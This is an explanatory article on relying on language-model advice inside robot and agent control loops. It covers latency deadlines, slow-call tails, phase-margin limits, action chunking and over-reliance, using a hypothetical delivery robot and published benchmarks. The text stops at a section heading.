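# Relying on a language model's advice inside a control loop: delay, cost, changing versions and misplaced trust

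## How a language model comes to advise a control loop

A control loop is a cycle in which a system senses its situation, chooses an action, acts and senses again. A thermostat runs a simple loop in which it reads the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and a little later reads the temperature again. Robots, driverless cars and software agents run faster and more complicated loops. Software agents are programs that carry out tasks on a computer by issuing commands and reading the results.

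Since about 2022, engineers have been connecting some of these systems to large language models, so that a system can send a question during a task and act on the reply. The models are useful for their general knowledge. A delivery robot's own software can steer around a chair, but it probably contains nothing about a handwritten sign reading "use other lift", which a language model can usually interpret. But the reply comes late, costs money and is sometimes wrong.

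### The loop and the model

Engineers call the rule that picks the action a policy. A programmer can write one by hand, or a system can learn one by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with numerical rewards. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) gives the standard description of one pass through the loop. The agent observes the state *s* of its environment, and its policy π selects an action *a*. The action changes the state to *s′*, and the agent observes *s′* along with a reward *r*, which it uses to improve π. The local controller is the part of a system that can choose actions without outside help. An adviser is a model or person outside the local controller whose answer the system may follow or ignore.

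A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains on broad data and other people use for many different jobs. Large language models are the best-known kind. They take in text and continue it, and many now also accept images, video and sound. They handle all of it as tokens, small units that average about three quarters of a word in English text. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview*, the reference page for a model that plans tasks for robots, gives a limit of 131,072 input tokens and 65,536 output tokens, far more than a typical question from a robot needs. Token counts still matter because providers usually charge by the token, and because a language model generates its output one token after another, so a long answer takes longer than a short one.

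Most of the strongest models are hosted models, which run on a provider's computers. Customers reach them over a network and usually pay by use. The customer's program makes an API (application programming interface) call, which is a request to another program in an agreed format. It sends the input tokens, waits, and receives the output with a count of the input and output tokens. Latency is the time from sending the question to having a usable answer. The model stores nothing between calls, so the software has to send the relevant facts again each time, and a one-line question can need several thousand tokens describing the map, the task and recent events.

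A language model does not run in a loop by itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook, explains that developers wrap the model in ordinary code called a harness. The harness writes the prompt (the text sent to the model), processes the answer, calls other tools and repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing without a person in it. The harness, which the system's builder writes, therefore determines how long to wait for an answer and what to do with it.

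### Where the model sits

The effect of a missing answer on the system depends mostly on the job the designer has given the model. Four jobs are common, and the oldest, suggesting a single action, predates large language models.

In Torrey and Taylor's experiments, one trained program taught another to play Pac-Man or to drive an underpowered car up a hill. The teacher watched the student and could suggest an action only 1,000 times in Pac-Man, roughly half the steps in one well-played game, and 100 times in the car task. Without a suggestion, the student followed its own policy. The same number of suggestions could help more when the teacher kept them for moments where the choice of action made a large difference to the score, and still more when the teacher used them on moves the student was about to get wrong.

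In that set-up, the teacher had already mastered the task and decided when to step in. Neither holds when a robot calls a language model. The idea of a learner that asks for help when its confidence is low is older still, and Torrey and Taylor credit it to a 1996 thesis by Clouse. They budgeted advice mainly because human students have limited patience, whereas a builder today does so to save money and time. Their warning that too much advice could hinder a student that differed enough from its teacher has held up.

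Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, put a language model in the teacher's place. Their learner moves through BabyAI, a simulated grid world with simple written instructions, and proposes its own action at every step. The controller may then call the model for an alternative. The learner's action goes ahead if the software cannot read the reply as a legal action, or if the suggested action fails a check against the learner's own estimates. A designer can therefore call the model at every step, occasionally or never, and a missing answer means only that the learner goes without a suggestion. Bad answers do more harm. Calling the model at every step and following it, about 3,400 calls over 60 episodes, did worse than never calling it on both tasks tested, because wrong suggestions overrode a policy that was improving by itself. The advisers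 were small models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so a builder can infer little from the size of that loss about the strongest models of late 2026, but the result is enough to rule out calling the model at every step as a safe default.

A planner sits higher up. It sets subgoals and leaves the movement to other software. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave this job to a language model in SayCan, a system for a mobile robot with one arm in an office kitchen. The robot had a library of skills such as "pick up the sponge", each with a learned estimate of its chance of success from the robot's current state. Given an instruction, the language model assigned each skill a probability of being the right next step. SayCan multiplied the two numbers and chose the skill with the highest product:

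next skill = the skill with the largest (chance that it succeeds here) × (probability that it is the right next step)

After the robot carried out that skill, SayCan added it to the prompt and ran the calculation again. This repeated until the winning entry was "done". A request for help with a spilled drink took four rounds: find a sponge, pick it up, bring it, done. So the system calls the planner about once per skill. If no answer comes, the robot finishes its current skill and then stands still, which is usually harmless in a kitchen.

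Across 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct plan 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Planning fell by only 3 points while execution fell by 14, so most of the decline came from the robot's skills rather than the language model's choices. Ahn and colleagues also acknowledge that when a skill failed, the information needed to change the plan might never reach the model. Later designs let the robot reconsider its plan partway through a task. In *Enabling Intelligent Interactions between an Agent and an LLM* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), for example, the robot keeps to its current plan unless a learned rule calls for a new one.

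Planners can be very slow. *Bridging Task Planning and Execution for Language-Conditioned Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) tested a two-armed robot with three different models. Perception, planning, scheduling and checking together took an average of 91.4 seconds with OpenAI's o3, which completed 80% of its runs, and 41.9 seconds with Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which completed 73.3%. The fastest, GPT-5.2, took 34.6 seconds and completed 5%. Delays that long are tolerable only when calls are rare. *GIVE* (2026) describes a system for robots that follow human gestures, which calls a hosted Gemini model once at the start of each phase of a task, at about 4.65 seconds a call. Google's current robot planner, which Hansen and Xu (2026) describe in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, works on the next step while the robot carries out the current one, to avoid what they call "stop-and-think" pauses.

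The third job is the least tolerant of a missing answer. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction and puts out motor commands. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces Google DeepMind's latest such model, released in November. An earlier version shows how a remote model can drive an arm. In *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the large part of the model ran in the cloud and answered in under 160 milliseconds, while a small part ran on the robot. About 250 milliseconds passed between the camera image and the resulting commands. The robot still acted 50 times a second because each answer held a chunk, a short sequence of actions. While the robot moves, the system has to call such a model several times a second or every few seconds, depending on the length of the chunk.

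Designers have handled the gap between one chunk running out and the next arriving in different ways. In *vla.cpp* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026), an arm performed 25 actions at 20 a second and then stood still until the next chunk came. It averaged 17.7 actions a second with a round trip of 111 milliseconds, and 5.0 with a round trip of 3,653 milliseconds. An arm over a table can stop and wait, but a walking robot needs something to keep it upright. In *From Tabletop to Walking Bot* (Minelli, Langella and colleagues, 2026), a local routine runs 50 times a second and sets the body's speed to zero between answers, while a separate controller handles balance. In *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026), the robot doesn't wait. Its software combines fresh camera images with the most recent output from the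 cloud, however old that is.

Longer chunks give a slow model more time to answer, but they bring stale advice, which is advice based on a situation that has changed by the time the system acts on it. When Minelli and colleagues used chunks of fifteen actions, or three seconds of movement, the robot went on executing commands that no longer matched the camera view. Chunks of one second made the motion jerky, and they settled on two seconds by trial. In this job the model is hardly an adviser in the strict sense, since the robot usually has no second policy that could finish the task without it.

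In the newest arrangement, used in software agents, a cheaper model consults a stronger one. The AI company Anthropic released a tool for this in April 2026, and its *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports better scores at a lower cost per task for some pairings. The cheaper model does the work from start to finish. When it reaches a decision it cannot settle, it calls the stronger model, which reads the whole record of the task so far and returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. The cheaper model determines when to call, with no fixed schedule, and the developer can cap the number of calls. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, offers a similar tool in which any model can advise any other.

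According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation, the cheaper model's output pauses while the stronger model works. If the stronger model is overloaded, hits a usage limit or runs out of time, the cheaper one receives an error code and continues without advice. OpenRouter's tool behaves the same way. This design handles the adviser's failures, but the cheaper model is also hosted, and the whole request fails if that model hits a usage limit. To keep the agent running through a network failure, a builder still needs a local controller underneath both models.

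Driverless cars already get advice from people in a similar way, and they are the best-documented comparison. Waymo's *Advice, not control* describes about 70 remote staff on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. The staff answer questions from the cars, which can use or reject the advice.

### A delivery robot as an example

The example here is a hypothetical robot that carries parcels along the corridors of a large building. Its figures are round numbers, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

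| Feature of the example robot | Value |
|---|---|
| Speed | 1.5 metres per second |
| Working time | 8 hours a day |
| Local controller | 20 actions a second |
| Typical latency of a call to the hosted model | 1.5 seconds |
| Slow calls | 8 seconds or more in 1 call in 100 |
| Size of a call | 3,000 input tokens, 200 output tokens |

The local controller doesn't need the model to follow the route, steer around obstacles or brake, but it isn't equipped to judge unusual situations. Suppose a cleaning trolley blocks the corridor and a paper sign hangs on the fire door beside it. The robot could wait, turn back, try another lift or ask a passer-by to move the trolley, but its own software can't rank those options well. So it sends the hosted model a description of the scene, the map and the delivery, and gets back about 150 words recommending one option. The model is an adviser because the robot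 may follow the recommendation or ignore it.

The split between a fast controller and a slow model reflects how quickly different things change. *Leap-VLA* (2026) estimates that the meaning of a scene (which objects are there, roughly where they are, what the task requires) changes about once a second, often less, while reacting to contact and moving objects takes 20 to 50 updates a second. The example robot's controller runs at the bottom of that range, acting 20 times a second, which is once every 7.5 centimetres at full speed and 576,000 times in a working day. A typical call to the model spans 30 of those actions, so no asking policy (the rule that decides at each moment whether to call the adviser) could have the model choose every one. The assumed latency of 1.5 seconds is fairly short compared with that of the planners above.

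The builder of this robot has to decide how much latency the loop can tolerate before the trolley has gone and the advice about it is out of date, and what the robot should do while it waits. The builder also has to set a daily budget for calls, which limits the choice of policy for when the robot asks. Once an answer arrives, there must be some way to decide whether the robot should follow it. Over-reliance means following advice when it is wrong and the robot would have done better alone. Under-reliance means rejecting, or never seeking, advice that would have improved the action. Measures against one can easily make the other worse.

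The remaining decisions concern the months after the robot goes into service. Providers replace their models, so the builder must choose between version pinning (requesting one fixed release) and always using the newest release. The robot also needs a fallback for when advice is late, missing or rejected. If the building has forty such robots calling the same model, the builder must also plan for a common-cause failure, a single fault that disables or misleads many of them at once.

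## Working out how much delay the loop can bear

The task determines the deadline for an answer, so a builder can usually work it out before choosing a model. The deadline is the time from when the robot observes a scene to the last moment when advice about that scene could still improve what the robot does. For the delivery robot, that period can end when the robot has to commit to an action or when the scene has changed so much that the answer no longer applies.

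The first limit is a matter of arithmetic. The distance a robot covers while it waits is its speed multiplied by the latency. At 1.5 metres per second, the example robot travels 2.25 metres during a typical call of 1.5 seconds and 12 metres during a slow one of 8 seconds. Rearranging the same sum gives the deadline:

deadline = (distance to the decision point − stopping distance) ÷ speed

Suppose the robot notices the cleaning trolley from 10 metres away and needs 1 metre to stop. That leaves 9 metres, which it covers in 6 seconds. A typical answer arrives with 4.5 seconds to spare, but a slow one arrives 2 seconds after the robot had to brake. At half the speed the robot has at least 12 seconds, so even the slow answer arrives in time, though the parcel is delivered later. A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second doubles the closing speed, so the gap shrinks by 4.5 metres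 during a typical call and 24 metres during a slow one. Avoiding people therefore has to stay with the local controller.

Once the robot has stopped, the deadline depends on how long the scene will stay the same and how long the robot may block the corridor, rather than on distance. There is no formula for this, so the builder has to watch the building for a while and record how long things stay put. If trolleys usually stand for several minutes, advice that is 8 seconds old is nearly as good as fresh advice, but a slow answer about whether to get into a lift is useless if the doors stay open for only 5 seconds.

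The measured delay should run from the observation until the action takes effect, which can be some time after the answer arrives. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, call this interval the action age. They give an example from a version of the video game Snake in which the snake moved one square every 667 milliseconds. A model chose to turn left, which was safe in the position it had been given. But the answer took 824 milliseconds, and by then the snake had moved down a row, where the same turn ran it into a fatal square.

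### Where the time goes

The latency of a call to a hosted model is a sum of five parts:

latency = network + queueing + reading the prompt + (output tokens × time per token) + parsing

The example robot's typical 1.5 seconds might divide up like this. The figures are again invented, to keep the sums easy.

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The request travels to the provider and the answer travels back | 0.1 s |
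| Queueing | The request waits for space on the provider's hardware | 0.1 s |
| Reading the prompt | The model processes 3,000 input tokens | 0.2 s |
| Generating the answer | The model produces 200 output tokens at 200 a second | 1.0 s |
| Parsing | The robot's software extracts the recommendation and matches it to an action | 0.1 s |

Generation takes two thirds of the time here, and the builder has a good deal of control over it. The robot uses only the chosen option, so the model can leave out the 150 words of explanation. An answer of 20 tokens would take 0.1 seconds to generate and bring the whole call down to 0.6 seconds. A model that reasons before answering has to generate the reasoning too, and at the same rate, 2,000 tokens of it would add 10 seconds.

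Providers and researchers often report only the time to first token. This suits a chatbot, because a person can start reading at the first word, but a robot usually can't act on the first word. Definitions also vary. *FairBatching* (2025), which concerns the software that schedules requests on a server, defines it as the time spent queueing and reading the prompt. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), which compares companies that host the same models, measures it from the customer's side, so it also includes network delay. A builder should instead time the whole call, from observation to usable action.

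### Why the slowest calls matter more than the average

If 99 calls in 100 take 1.5 seconds and one takes 8, the average is 1.57 seconds, which barely reflects the slow call, during which the robot travels 12 metres. Fast calls don't make up for slow ones, because an answer that arrives 4 seconds before the deadline is no more useful than one that arrives 1 second before it. The builder therefore needs to know how often calls miss the deadline. If each call has a 1% chance of being slow, a robot that makes 100 calls a day has a 63% chance of at least one slow call on any given day.

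Response times from real services can vary much more than this. In *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025) sent the same question to several hosted models once an hour for five days. The response time of Llama-3.1-405B on the provider Together AI ranged from 6.5 to 450 seconds, while that of Gemini-1.5-Pro hardly varied. The variation also depended on where the calls came from. For Llama-3.1-70B, the standard deviation was 135% of the average from Wisconsin and 43% from South Carolina. They suggest that queues for scarce hardware or noise in the provider's cloud are likely causes.

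Those models are now old, but response times still vary widely. Pan and colleagues timed MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, which its maker promotes for its speed, while it played a version of Super Mario. Half its answers came within 0.88 seconds, but 1 in 20 took more than 13.64 seconds. With DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, another model marketed as fast, half the answers in an obstacle-running game came within 5.4 seconds, but 1 in 20 took more than 49.7 seconds.

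Paying for faster service can reduce latency and make it vary less, but it doesn't set an upper limit. When Bian and colleagues paid for OpenAI's priority service, GPT-4o's average latency fell from 9.4 seconds to 5.1, and its standard deviation fell from 26% of the average to 16%.

Load also affects delay, so a builder has to look at the median and the slow tail together. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) compares programs that run language models on servers. In one test, the median time to first token was 0.52 seconds and the 95th percentile was 12.5 seconds, 24 times as long, because some requests got stuck behind others while most went straight through. In another, with prompts of 8,192 tokens, the 95th percentile was only 2.2 times the median, but the median was 63 seconds because the queue had grown so long that nearly every request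 waited in it.

A short test can easily miss rare slow calls. If 1 call in 100 is slow, a trial of 100 calls has a 37% chance of containing no slow call at all, and a trial of 300 has a 5% chance. These figures hold only if slow calls are scattered at random. They tend to come in bunches when the provider is busy, so the trial should cover several days, including the busiest hours.

### Delay inside a feedback loop

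Delay can also cause trouble in a loop that never misses a deadline in the sense above. For example, someone adjusting a shower at the end of a long pipe turns the tap towards hot, feels no change, turns it further, and is then scalded. They then turn it back too far for the same reason. Each correction is reasonable given what the person can feel, but it takes effect so late that it adds to the next error.

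Control engineers express this kind of lateness as a phase lag. They treat the swing of the system from one side to the other and back as a cycle of 360 degrees and ask what share of the cycle the delay takes up:

lag in degrees = 360 × frequency × delay

The frequency is in cycles per second, or hertz (Hz), and the delay is in seconds. A correction that arrives half a cycle late, a lag of 180 degrees, pushes in the same direction as the error it was meant to cancel. Whether the swings then grow depends on how strongly the loop reacts. The crossover frequency is the frequency at which a disturbance comes back the same size after one trip round the loop. In most loops, slower disturbances come back larger and faster ones smaller, so the crossover frequency roughly measures how quickly the loop can correct errors. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can take at that frequency before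 its swings stop dying away.

Suppose the loop that keeps the delivery robot in the middle of the corridor has a crossover frequency of 0.5 Hz and a phase margin of 50 degrees. The longest delay it can take is the one whose lag uses up the whole margin:

50 ÷ (360 × 0.5) = 0.28 seconds

*Delay and delay margin*, a set of online course notes, derives the same rule in radians and calls the result the delay margin. A typical call of 1.5 seconds would add 270 degrees of lag, more than five times what this loop can tolerate. A slow call of 8 seconds would add 1,440 degrees, or four complete cycles. Even an answer shortened to 20 tokens would take 0.6 seconds, which is twice the limit.

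A delay of 0.28 seconds also puts the loop at the edge of instability, so nobody should design to it. *Phase Margin*, a lecture from a control course, describes the margin as a safety factor against delays and errors in the engineer's model of the machine, and gives 45 degrees as a rule of thumb. To keep 45 degrees, the robot's steering loop can lose only 5 degrees to delay, which allows 0.028 seconds.

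In *Time delays*, Frazzoli (2010) teaches MIT students two standard remedies. The engineer can add a component that shifts the phase forward at the crossover frequency, or lower the crossover frequency, which makes the loop slower to respond. With a margin of 50 degrees, a delay of 1.5 seconds requires a crossover below 0.09 Hz, or one cycle every 11 seconds. The robot would cover 16 metres in each cycle and would hit the wall long before its steering finished correcting.

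The more strongly a controller reacts, the less delay the loop can bear. Frazzoli and *Delay and delay margin* use the same simple example, a system that is stable at any gain (how hard the controller pushes for a given error) as long as there is no delay. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, it becomes unstable once the gain exceeds about 8.4. With a delay of 1 second, the limit is 2.26. In another worked example from *Delay and delay margin*, a tenfold increase in gain cuts the tolerable delay from 3.49 seconds to 0.296.

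So the hosted model can't steer this robot, but it can choose which corridor to take while a local controller corrects the steering 20 times a second to keep the robot in the middle. The model's delay is then outside the steering loop and can't destabilise it. But if the model keeps revising the route in response to what happened after its last piece of advice, it and the local controller form a slower loop with its own limit. By the same arithmetic, that loop should make its corrections over tens of seconds. These formulas assume a constant delay and a system that responds in proportion to its input. A language model's delay varies and its response isn't proportional, so the results are good for ruling designs out but much weaker as proof that a design is safe.

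### The same agents under different clocks

Slower models often make better choices, but most tests can't measure whether those choices make up for the delay, because they pause the simulated world while the model generates its answer. RealtimeBench, which Pan and colleagues published in October 2026, runs the same tasks both with and without that pause.

The benchmark has 180 tasks across six kinds of game, including Tetris, Snake and the Mario game. The models receive a text description of the game and choose from a list of legal actions. While an answer is pending, the game carries on with the last action still in force. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure progress towards a fixed target in each game. Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds to answer, with Jev, a model built to pick quickly from a set of options, which took about half a second.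 Averaging their scores over the six games, with ten test tasks in each, gives this:

| Clock | GPT-6.1-sol | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Paused while the model answers | 43.9 | 28.3 |
| Live | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 1.5 times faster | 1.5 | 10.9 |
| Twice as fast | 1.5 | 6.6 |

With the clock paused, GPT-6.1-sol, the slower model, was clearly better and won five games out of six. With the clock running, it lost 97% of its score, and in Tetris it fell from 57 to zero. Speeding the game up further made no difference to its score, which was already close to zero, while Jev's score halved when the clock speed doubled. GPT-6.1-sol was running at medium reasoning effort and might have lost less at a lower setting. Even so, anyone who had chosen a model from the paused scores would have chosen the one that did much worse with the clock running.

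Faster models did not always score higher. The fastest, JevK5 4B, answered in a quarter of a second on average and scored 7.4. StartLux 27B had the highest live score, 16.6, though it was one of the slower models in the quick-choice group at 0.82 seconds. The smaller StartLux 4B took 0.28 seconds and scored 12.2.

The comparison between those two models is the most useful part of the benchmark for a builder, because the result depends on the deadline in each game. In Snake, the position changes every 0.667 seconds. The larger model's median answer took 0.86 seconds, and it scored 2.4 against the smaller model's 21.5. The larger model's extra ability helped in the two games where it answered in time. Its median answer took 0.47 seconds in Tetris, where it scored 33.1 against 7.9, and 0.34 seconds in the obstacle-running game, where it scored 37.2 against 2.0. Some of these gaps may be luck,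 since each game had only ten tasks. Answering in time also didn't guarantee a good score, as Clef-flash 9B answered Snake in 0.3 seconds and scored 0.2.

The sensible rule is to fix the deadline and choose the strongest model whose slow calls still meet it. The deadline depends partly on the robot's own behaviour. When a delivery robot has stopped in front of a trolley, very little changes while it waits, so its situation is close to the paused condition and a slow, strong model may well be the right choice. If it asks the same question while moving, its situation is more like the live game. A slow model can also help outside the loop, as GPT-6.1-sol did when Pan and colleagues had it write instructions for Jev between games.

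Some of the loss also comes from how the model was trained. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Snake and on Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road. They measured time in tokens, a method that *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) had used to keep hardware speed from affecting the comparison. A version trained in games that waited for it lost at least 97% of its reward when the game advanced every 50 tokens. Another version was trained against a running clock and received new observations while it reasoned. When the interval shrank from 400 tokens to 50, it lost only 18% of its reward on the kinds of task it had trained on. It also beat a version that didn't reason at all. Reasoning under time pressure can therefore be worth the delay, at least in two simple games. A builder who rents a hosted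 model usually can't retrain it this way.

### How long driverless cars wait for a person

Driverless cars that ask people for advice face the same problem on public roads. In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven driverless-car companies for their average and worst-case delays. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by his office, gives the figures they were willing to provide.

| Company | One-way delay | Worst case |
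|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo | 150 ms to US staff, 250 ms to staff abroad | No figure published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | No figure published |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to person, 80 ms back | No figure published |
| Zoox | No figure published | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | No figure published | No figure published |

These are much shorter than any call to a language model discussed so far, but they cover only the time a signal takes to travel one way. A model call should be compared with the whole exchange, including the time the person takes to read the scene and choose a reply. In its letter to the senator, Aurora (2026) gave no time for this and said that a truck that got no reply would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's letter gives the average as "a matter of seconds". A car at 13 metres per second, about 30 miles an hour, covers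 3 metres in a quarter of a second and 39 metres in three seconds. So a person advising a Waymo is about as slow as a typical call to a hosted model, and the network accounts for a small part of the delay.

The companies say that nothing urgent depends on the reply. The car keeps driving itself while it waits, and Waymo's cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests before anyone has answered. Sending the request early, while there is still plenty of road left, makes this more likely. Motional's cars usually send requests when they are stationary or moving very slowly, which also allows more time for a reply.

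The senator's staff were not satisfied. They cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can be dangerous when a person drives a car remotely, but they found no research or federal standard that identifies a dangerous delay for remote advice. Each company has set its own threshold. The staff also cite a Waymo that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information, though nobody has established that delay played a part. A single legal limit in milliseconds would be hard to defend, because a car parked at a road closure can tolerate a much longer delay than one moving in traffic. It is reasonable to expect each company to publish its deadline for each kind of question and the share of replies that miss it, but none has done so.

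### Setting the limit for each decision

Without a standard to follow, a builder has to set a delay limit for each decision. The builder starts by listing everything the robot might ask about and giving each item a deadline. The deadline comes from the distance formula if the robot is moving and from observing the building if it isn't. Any decision that is part of a fast feedback loop also needs the phase-margin check.

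The builder should then time complete calls, with prompts and answers of realistic length, from the network the robot will use, and with as many robots calling at once as the building will have. The most important result is the share of calls that miss each deadline. The results should also include the median and the 95th and 99th percentiles, which *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* recommends publishing in comparisons of providers.

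A simulator can then show how the delay affects the task, if its clock keeps running. Zheng et al. (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, warn that simulators that freeze during a call can overestimate an agent's performance. Their correction is to move the simulator forward after each call, before the agent may act, by the latency multiplied by the frame rate. At 20 frames a second, the example robot's simulator moves forward 30 frames after a typical call and 160 after a slow one.

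For the delivery robot, still with 1 metre of stopping distance, the list might begin like this:

| Decision | Deadline | Typical call (1.5 s) | Slow call (8 s) | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the steering | 0.03 s | Too late | Too late | Local controller |
| Brake for a person 2 metres ahead | 0.7 s | Too late | Too late | Local controller |
| Choose which side to pass a trolley 10 metres ahead | 6 s | In time | Too late | Depends on the design |
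| Choose between two lifts 31 metres ahead | 20 s | In time | In time | Hosted model |
| Find another route after stopping at a blocked door | About a minute | In time | In time | Hosted model |

In the third row, the model would answer in time 99 times out of 100, and a demonstration would probably go well. But in a building where forty robots each asked that question ten times a day, about four answers a day would come too late. The builder can slow the robot down when it sees an obstacle, have it query the model from further away, or give the decision to the local controller. If the model still makes the decision, the robot has to be able to handle late answers safely.

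## Keeping the system running while the model answers

After setting a deadline for each decision, the builder has to decide what the robot does while it waits for the model's answer. The robot can stand still or carry on under its local controller. It can also request several actions at once and carry them out while the next batch is on its way. Or the builder can have the model do its reasoning beforehand, so that the robot doesn't need it during the task.

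| Design | What the builder gains | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | The robot is still where it was when it asked | The robot loses working time, and everything around it keeps changing |
| Act locally while waiting | The robot responds at its normal speed | The answer may come too late to correct a bad local choice |
| Request several actions at once | A slow model can produce continuous movement | Later actions rest on an old observation, and the supply can run out |
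| Prepare the model's knowledge in advance | The robot doesn't wait for the slow model at all | The preparation doesn't cover every situation |

### Stopping to wait

Stopping is the simplest design, and it works well when little is changing, as for a delivery robot parked at a blocked door. Zheng et al. measured how much stopping hurts performance when a lot is changing, using HAZARD, a simulator in which a robot rescues objects from a fire, a flood or a high wind. The score is the share of the objects' total value that the robot saves, with damaged objects counting half. The hazard kept developing while the robot stood still and waited for a language model to choose each move.

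All seven language models beat a set of hand-written rules when the simulator paused while they answered. When it kept running, the rules, which had no delay, took 26 actions and saved 19% of the value, more than five of the models did. GPT-3.5 did best of the models, saving 25%. It took 2.5 seconds per decision, which left time for 11 actions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 13 seconds per decision, which left time for four actions, and saved 7%.

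Pauses can also harm the robot's movement. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, point out that repeated pauses change how the robot moves, so the model has to act in conditions missing from its training data. Some tasks, such as catching a ball, don't allow the robot to pause at all.

### Using one chunk while the next is on its way

A robot that takes its movements from a vision-language-action model can avoid the pause by requesting the next chunk before it has used up the current one. Engineers call this asynchronous execution. Qu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Tuner*, give an example with chunks of 12 actions, a delay of 4 steps and 8 actions executed from each chunk:

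1. At step 5, the robot sends the model its latest observation. It goes on with actions 5 to 8 from the old chunk.
2. The new chunk arrives in time for step 9. It contains 12 actions, for steps 5 to 16.
3. The software discards the first 4, because steps 5 to 8 have already passed.
4. The robot executes the other 8, for steps 9 to 16.

The robot sends its next request at step 13, four steps before these actions run out, and the cycle repeats. It never has to stop, because the chunk is long enough to cover both the delay and the actions that follow:

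delay + actions executed ≤ chunk length

Here 4 + 8 = 12, which just fits. If the delay rises to 6, the sum is 14 and the chunk is two actions short. This is what happens to the request at step 13:

| | Delay of 4 steps | Delay of 6 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Last action in the old chunk | Step 16 | Step 16 |
| New chunk arrives in time for | Step 17 | Step 19 |
| Steps with no action | None | 17 and 18 |
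| Actions left in the new chunk | 8 | 6 |

If the delay stays at 6 and the schedule doesn't change, the robot moves for six steps, has nothing to do for two, then moves for six again. At 20 actions a second, a tenth of a second of extra delay is enough to turn smooth running into stuttering.

The builder can close the gap by executing only 6 actions from each chunk and sending each request two steps earlier, since 6 + 6 = 12. That is as far as it goes. Black and colleagues give the full condition as

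delay ≤ actions executed ≤ chunk length − delay

so the delay can't exceed half the chunk. With a delay of 7, only 5 actions of each chunk are still usable, and they run out before the next chunk arrives. Because delays vary, their software plans for the longest delay among recent calls.

Chunks suit models that answer within a fraction of a second, and the same arithmetic rules them out for the example robot's hosted model. A typical call of 1.5 seconds spans 30 of the robot's actions, so the chunk would need at least 60 actions, enough to drive 4.5 metres. To cover a slow call of 8 seconds, it would need 320 actions, and the robot would drive up to 24 metres based on one observation.

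### Joining the chunks together

Even when the new chunk arrives in time, it may not fit the old one. In an example from Black and colleagues, the old chunk takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it underneath. If the software switches between them partway, the arm jerks. Averaging them reduces the jerk, but the arm then follows a path that is in neither chunk.

Their remedy, real-time chunking, makes the model generate each new chunk as a continuation of the old one. It works with models that start from random numbers and refine them into a chunk over several passes. For example, suppose a chunk has 16 actions, the delay is 4 steps, and the robot executes 5 actions per chunk. The robot will carry out 4 more actions from the old plan before the new chunk arrives, so the software fixes the first 4 actions of the new chunk at those values. It pulls the next 7 towards the old plan,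 less strongly the further ahead they are. The last 5 have no counterpart in the old plan, so the model fills them in freely. Image editors use the same technique, called inpainting, to fill a hole in a photograph so that it matches its surroundings.

Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on a two-armed robot that lit a candle with a match, plugged in network cables and folded laundry, among other tasks. The 480 attempts took 28 hours of robot time. When they added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay, the robot's rate of work held steady with real-time chunking but kept falling as the delay grew with stop-and-wait. Averaging made the arms shake enough to trigger the robot's protective stop. The robot also finished tasks sooner with real-time chunking even when they excluded pauses from the timing, which suggests that it made fewer mistakes. To use real-time chunking, a builder needs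 access to the model's refinement passes, which a hosted model's API doesn't usually give.

*VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) corrects a different error. The arm moves during the delay, so the model plans from a position the arm has already left. The software has the list of actions the arm will carry out in that time, so it can calculate where the arm will be when the delay ends. If the arm is at 10 centimetres and its next two actions each move it 2 centimetres, VLASH gives the model a position of 14 centimetres. The model needs extra training first, because current models make little use of the position reading. Tang and colleagues paired the same camera image with several later positions and the correct actions for each, so the model had to use the position.

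In Kinetix, a simulator of fast tasks such as throwing and catching, VLASH succeeded 81.7% of the time at a delay of 4 steps, compared with 51.2% for switching straight to the new chunk. A real arm playing table tennis returned 11 out of 20 serves with VLASH and none with stop-and-wait, straight switching or real-time chunking. Real-time chunking probably did better in Black and colleagues' tests because laundry, unlike a ball, stays still while the model answers. It also needs extra computation, which roughly doubled the model's latency in Tang and colleagues' measurements.

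VLASH predicts where the arm will be, but the camera image is still old. Qu and colleagues train a predictor to estimate both the robot's state and the model's internal representation of the scene at the moment the new chunk takes over. The new chunk starts from that moment, so the software discards no actions. The condition relaxes to delay ≤ actions executed ≤ chunk length, so the robot in the example could keep moving at a delay of 6. Qu and colleagues report better success rates and smoother motion in simulation and on two real robots. However, the prediction is based on the robot's own planned actions, so it can't anticipate someone stepping into the corridor.

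### Smooth motion and quick reaction

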